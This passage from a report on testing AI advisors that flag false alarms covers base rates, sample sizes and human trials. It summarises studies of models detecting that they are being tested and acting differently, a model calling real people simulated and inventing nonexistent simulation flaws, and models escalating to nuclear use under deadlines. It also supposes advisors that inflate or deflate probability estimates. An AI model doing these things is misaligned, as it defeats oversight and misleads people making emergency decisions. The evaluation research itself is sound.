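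Test cases should come in matched sets, as in training, so that two cases differ only in the detail that should change the answer. ALERT-BENCH, the security test described earlier, had no matched sets, and two detection rules were enough to identify nearly all of its attacks. Its construction is otherwise a good model. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded logs in time order through working alert software and hid the correct answers until scoring. But they labelled an alert harmless if it matched no recorded attack. In a log of real alarms, that rule would count undiscovered emergencies as false alarms.

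Developers should also keep whole types of fault and event out of training. If duplicated records appear in both training and testing, a good score may show only that the advisor recognises duplicated records. Testers can hold out duplicated records in one round and stuck sensors in the next. The security detectors described earlier did much worse on some kinds of attack left out of their training.

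No test can include a fault that nobody has thought of, but the log can be used to estimate how common such faults are. If 200 false alarms include six types of fault that occurred only once each, a standard estimate is that 6/200, or 3%, of future false alarms will come from types not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same count to calculate an upper limit that holds no matter when the testers stop sampling. This approach works for faults because they are common enough to sample, but disasters are too rare.

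### Three advisors compared

Suppose the detector from the first example reads 10,000 reports, 10 of which describe the event. It raises alarms for all 10 and for about 100 of the others. One advisor never flags these alarms, one always flags them, and one discriminates, flagging 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. To calculate accuracy, we count an unflagged alarm as "event" and everything else as "no event". We use the same illustrative losses that we used earlier to set thresholds.

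| | Never flags | Always flags | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.00% | 99.90% | 99.89% |
| Real alarms flagged | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| False alarms left unflagged | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Chance that an unflagged alarm is real | 9% | No such alarms | 47% |
| Loss if people check all flagged alarms | 10,000 | 5,550 | 1,955 |
| Loss if people ignore all flagged alarms | 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |

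The advisor that flags everything scores highest on accuracy, even though its flags carry no information. A system that never raised an alarm would also score 99.90%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes this weakness of accuracy for rare events in general.

The ranking by loss depends on how often people ignore flagged alarms. If they ignore more than about 5% of them, flagging everything is worse than never flagging. The discriminating advisor remains better than never flagging until people ignore about 89% of flagged alarms.

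### What each measure leaves out

Testers can measure wrongly flagged emergencies as a share of real alarms or as a share of flagged alarms. The discriminating advisor flags 91 alarms, including one of the 10 real ones, so the first figure is 10% and the second is 1.1%. Testers should report the first, because the second would be low for almost any advisor when most alarms are false. Neither figure shows whether somebody checked the flagged emergency in time. Testers who report the share of false alarms left unflagged should also include the first figure, since flagging everything reduces that share to zero.

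The predictive value of an unflagged alarm (47% in the table) changes with the base rate, so testers have to recalculate it for the setting where people will use the advisor. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows how large the error can be if they don't. The paper's detector scanned stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and official calendars showed which detections were real. All 126 detections on scheduled Federal Reserve meeting days were real, as were 91% of those on the first Fridays of months. On the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month, only 18.3% were real, whereas someone who averaged the first two results would have expected about 95.5%.

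Bayes' theorem gave 17.7% for those days, using their own base rate and detection rate. The problem could not have shown up on the Federal Reserve days, because every one had an announcement and so the detector could not raise a false alarm. The researchers calculated that the detector would accept 36% of price windows with no announcement.

A test set can contain many real events and still give a realistic predictive value. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for software that looks for early cancer in images of the gullet. The final test had 23,176 images without cancer and 3,232 with it. For scoring, the organisers drew 1,000 samples, each with all the cancer-free images but only enough cancer images for a ratio of 100 to 1. Several systems were good at ranking cancer images above cancer-free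 ones, but for most of the 11 teams, few positive results were correct.

Calibration should be measured only on alarms, for the reasons given earlier, but even then a useless advisor can be perfectly calibrated. An advisor that gave each of the 110 alarms a 9% chance of being real would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which to check first. The Brier score has a similar weakness, because an advisor that always answers zero scores almost as well as one that gives the true probabilities.

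Expected loss combines both kinds of error, but the result depends on the weights. Testers should therefore also publish the separate error rates so that others can apply their own weights. Some common scores contain weights that nobody chose. F1, for example, is a kind of average of the share of real events found and the share of alarms that are correct. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) points out that F1's trade-off between the two errors shifts with the base rate. If we count only unflagged alarms, the discriminating advisor's F1 is 0.62 with one real event in 1,000 reports, but would be 0.94 with one in 10.

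Risk-coverage curves and recall within an alert budget, both explained earlier, are useful for choosing a threshold once these basic rates are known.

### How many real events a test needs

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If an advisor handles n real events and wrongly flags none, the upper limit on its true rate of wrong flags, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses this formula for side effects that no patient in a small trial had. A good approximation is 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three.

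| Real events, none wrongly flagged | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With a single error, a limit of 1% requires 473 real events instead of 299. In the comparison above, the discriminating advisor wrongly flagged one of 10 real alarms, so its true rate could be as high as 39%.

Each important kind of event needs its own count. If only 15 of 60 real events look implausible, an advisor that flags none of them in testing could still wrongly flag up to 18% of implausible-looking emergencies.

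The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so 60 rewritten versions of one outbreak can't be counted as 60 separate cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about developers' safety tests, some of which count repeated runs of a single task. Suppose testers write 30 versions of each of 10 emergencies, and the advisor's errors on versions of the same emergency have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula given earlier for repeated reports, the 300 cases are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. A perfect score would then be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%, instead of 1%.

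*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters when estimating a false-positive rate. Its test of an AI evaluation method found no false positives among 20 components, which gives an upper confidence limit of 13.9% on the rate. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives 54 cases, also with no false positives, and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components and adds that even the 13.9% limit does not cover kinds of component absent from the test.

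### When the advisor recognises the test

Testers can invent 300 emergencies, but the advisor may notice that they are invented. Any safety test has this problem, and it is worse here because the skill being tested is noticing when something looks artificial. An advisor might flag a case because the whole scenario looks staged, without finding the injected fault, and get credit for a skill it doesn't have. It might also lose credit for flagging an invented emergency that the test treats as real, even though it was right that the emergency was fake.

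Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so models may notice less often when nobody asks. But counting only unprompted mentions of a test would give too low a figure, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

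In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned obvious signs, such as questions written like an exam.

The opposite mistake, doubting a real emergency, is more dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model wrongly stated that real people were simulated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra often described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others. The model also reported flaws in the simulation that did not exist. An advisor that invents such flaws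 during a real emergency could write a detailed and convincing flag that wrongly calls the emergency implausible.

It is less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed this suspicion and in 39% of the others. More obvious hazards may have caused both the suspicion and the caution, so the difference does not prove that suspicion made the model safer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

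An advisor that suspects it is being tested may flag an alarm as implausible just because the situation looks like a drill. Testers should therefore give credit for a flag only if it names the fault they injected. They can also ask a separate session of the model which cases look like tests, then compare the advisor's flags on those cases with its flags on the rest. If the advisor does well only on cases that look like tests, its overall score is not evidence of how it will perform in real use.

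More cases of the same kind will not solve this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that adding cases can reveal only so much if a model infers it is being tested and then follows a single policy. Three hundred correct answers might show only how the advisor behaves in tests.

Testers also need to know what caused the suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If an advisor suspects a drill because a file has an odd name, testers should fix the file. If it suspects a drill because it believes missile attacks never happen, it would probably react the same way to a real attack, so testers should count the wrong flag as a failure.

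### Building realistic cases from logs

The best way to make a test case realistic is to start with a real record. Williams and colleagues take real conversations, keep the beginning of each, and have a new model write the next reply. The model identified the resulting conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Ordinary logs contain few or no disasters, so testers have to add them. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real programming sessions partway through and had another model continue them with a planted situation. A judge compared 90 of these continuations with other real sessions and chose the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios written from scratch. In 900 trials, no model stated outright that it was in a test, and five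 seemed unsure. One of those called an invented file identifier a "fake mocked value", so such a test is most likely to fail because of its planted details.

Testers could build an alarm test from one night's real sensor logs, weather and staff messages up to a certain minute, then add an attack or a fault. They can sometimes use real signals for the event too. For example, routine missile launches provide real sensor data, so testers only have to invent the context that makes a launch an attack.

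If the advisor can search records or query another sensor, something has to produce believable answers. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the replies of software tools. At first, a judge mistook simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past replies from the same tools and read-only network services.

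Making a scenario more realistic can remove the thing it was meant to test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the tested model criticised each step of a simulated scenario and chose the most realistic version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the simulation over a real conversation 26% of the time, up from 10%. For the stronger Opus 4.8, the figure rose only from 2% to 7%. The revised scenarios also followed their instructions less closely. In an alarm test, such revisions might remove the implausible detail from a real attack, so a person should check that each finished case still contains it.

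### Changing only the deadline

A model that is cautious when it has plenty of time may behave differently under a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On the escalation scale, nuclear threats were at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The median of the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 in both kinds of game.

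The sample is small, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The models are also no longer current, and they were making decisions rather than giving advice. But *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reasonably concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough.

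Testers can isolate the effect of a deadline by giving an alarm advisor the same evidence with a two-minute deadline, a ten-minute deadline or none. The deadline affects only the harm from waiting, so the advisor's recommendation may change, but its estimate of the probability that the alarm is real should not. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a 5% probability justifies a check if the delay would cause a loss of 500, but a full alarm if the loss would be 5,000. An advisor that raises its estimate from 5% to 40% as time runs out is exaggerating the evidence to justify acting quickly. One that lowers its estimate might persuade people to ignore a real attack. Testers should also record whether the advisor reports the checks it had no time to make.

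### Trials with the people who decide

The next step is to measure what people do with the flags. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, breaks the expected loss from an AI failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity of that harm

An advisor's doubt is misplaced when it flags a real emergency as implausible. Tests of the advisor measure how often that happens, but only a trial with people can measure how often it leads to harm. Suppose one advisor wrongly flags 10% of real emergencies and people fail to check 20% of those, so they miss 2% of real emergencies. A second advisor wrongly flags only 5%, but its flags are so persuasive that people fail to check 80% of them. They then miss 4% of real emergencies, so the more accurate advisor does more harm.

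A trial should use the people who will receive the alarms and assign them at random to see no flags, specific flags or the same general warning on every alarm. Cases should also appear in random order, which they did not in Jabbour's study of clinicians. The most important cases are real emergencies wrongly flagged as implausible. For these, the researchers should record whether each person made the check, how long it took and what they did next, rather than rely on asking people whether the flags were helpful.

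Emergencies should be rare in the trial too. If half the alarms are real, participants will learn to check every one, which they may not do after months of false alarms. It is more realistic to add a few simulated emergencies to ordinary shifts. People outside the trial must know which ones are simulated, and the simulated alarms must not reach anyone who could send armed police or order an attack.

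### Silent running and monitoring after release

Before showing flags to anyone, developers should run the advisor silently beside the existing system and record each flag before the outcome is known. This measures how the advisor handles false alarms that occur in real use, including those caused by faults that no tester invented. It provides very little evidence about real emergencies, because they are rare. If one occurs every ten years, a year of silent running has about a 10% chance of including one.

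The developers should also write down the error rates they expect, then measure the actual rates the same way after release. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 with 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, but one kind was 21 times as common as predicted. They also warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

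After an advisor is released, its mistaken flags can go unnoticed. If people stop investigating flagged alarms, the log may record all of them as false, including any that were real. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a study reports no harm from a treatment, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For an advisor's flags, this means fully investigating a random sample of the flagged alarms, however improbable they seem.

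If 300 such investigations find no real event, then probably fewer than 1% of flagged alarms are real. The advisor could still be wrongly flagging a much larger share of real events. If the event were ten times rarer than in the comparison above, an advisor that wrongly flagged one real event in 10 would usually pass, because only about one flagged alarm in 900 would be real.

Staff reports of bad flags are useful for finding problems but not for estimating how common they are, because nobody knows how many went unreported. For the same reason, official guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often side effects occur, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

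Test results also go out of date. Srivastava proposes recording, with each result, the exact system tested, an expiry date and everything the result depends on. Replacing a sensor would then invalidate the fault tests and calibration that used the old one, while a trial of how officers respond to flags could remain valid. Nobody has tested whether such records improve decisions, but without them a developer could easily keep citing a test of a system that has since changed.
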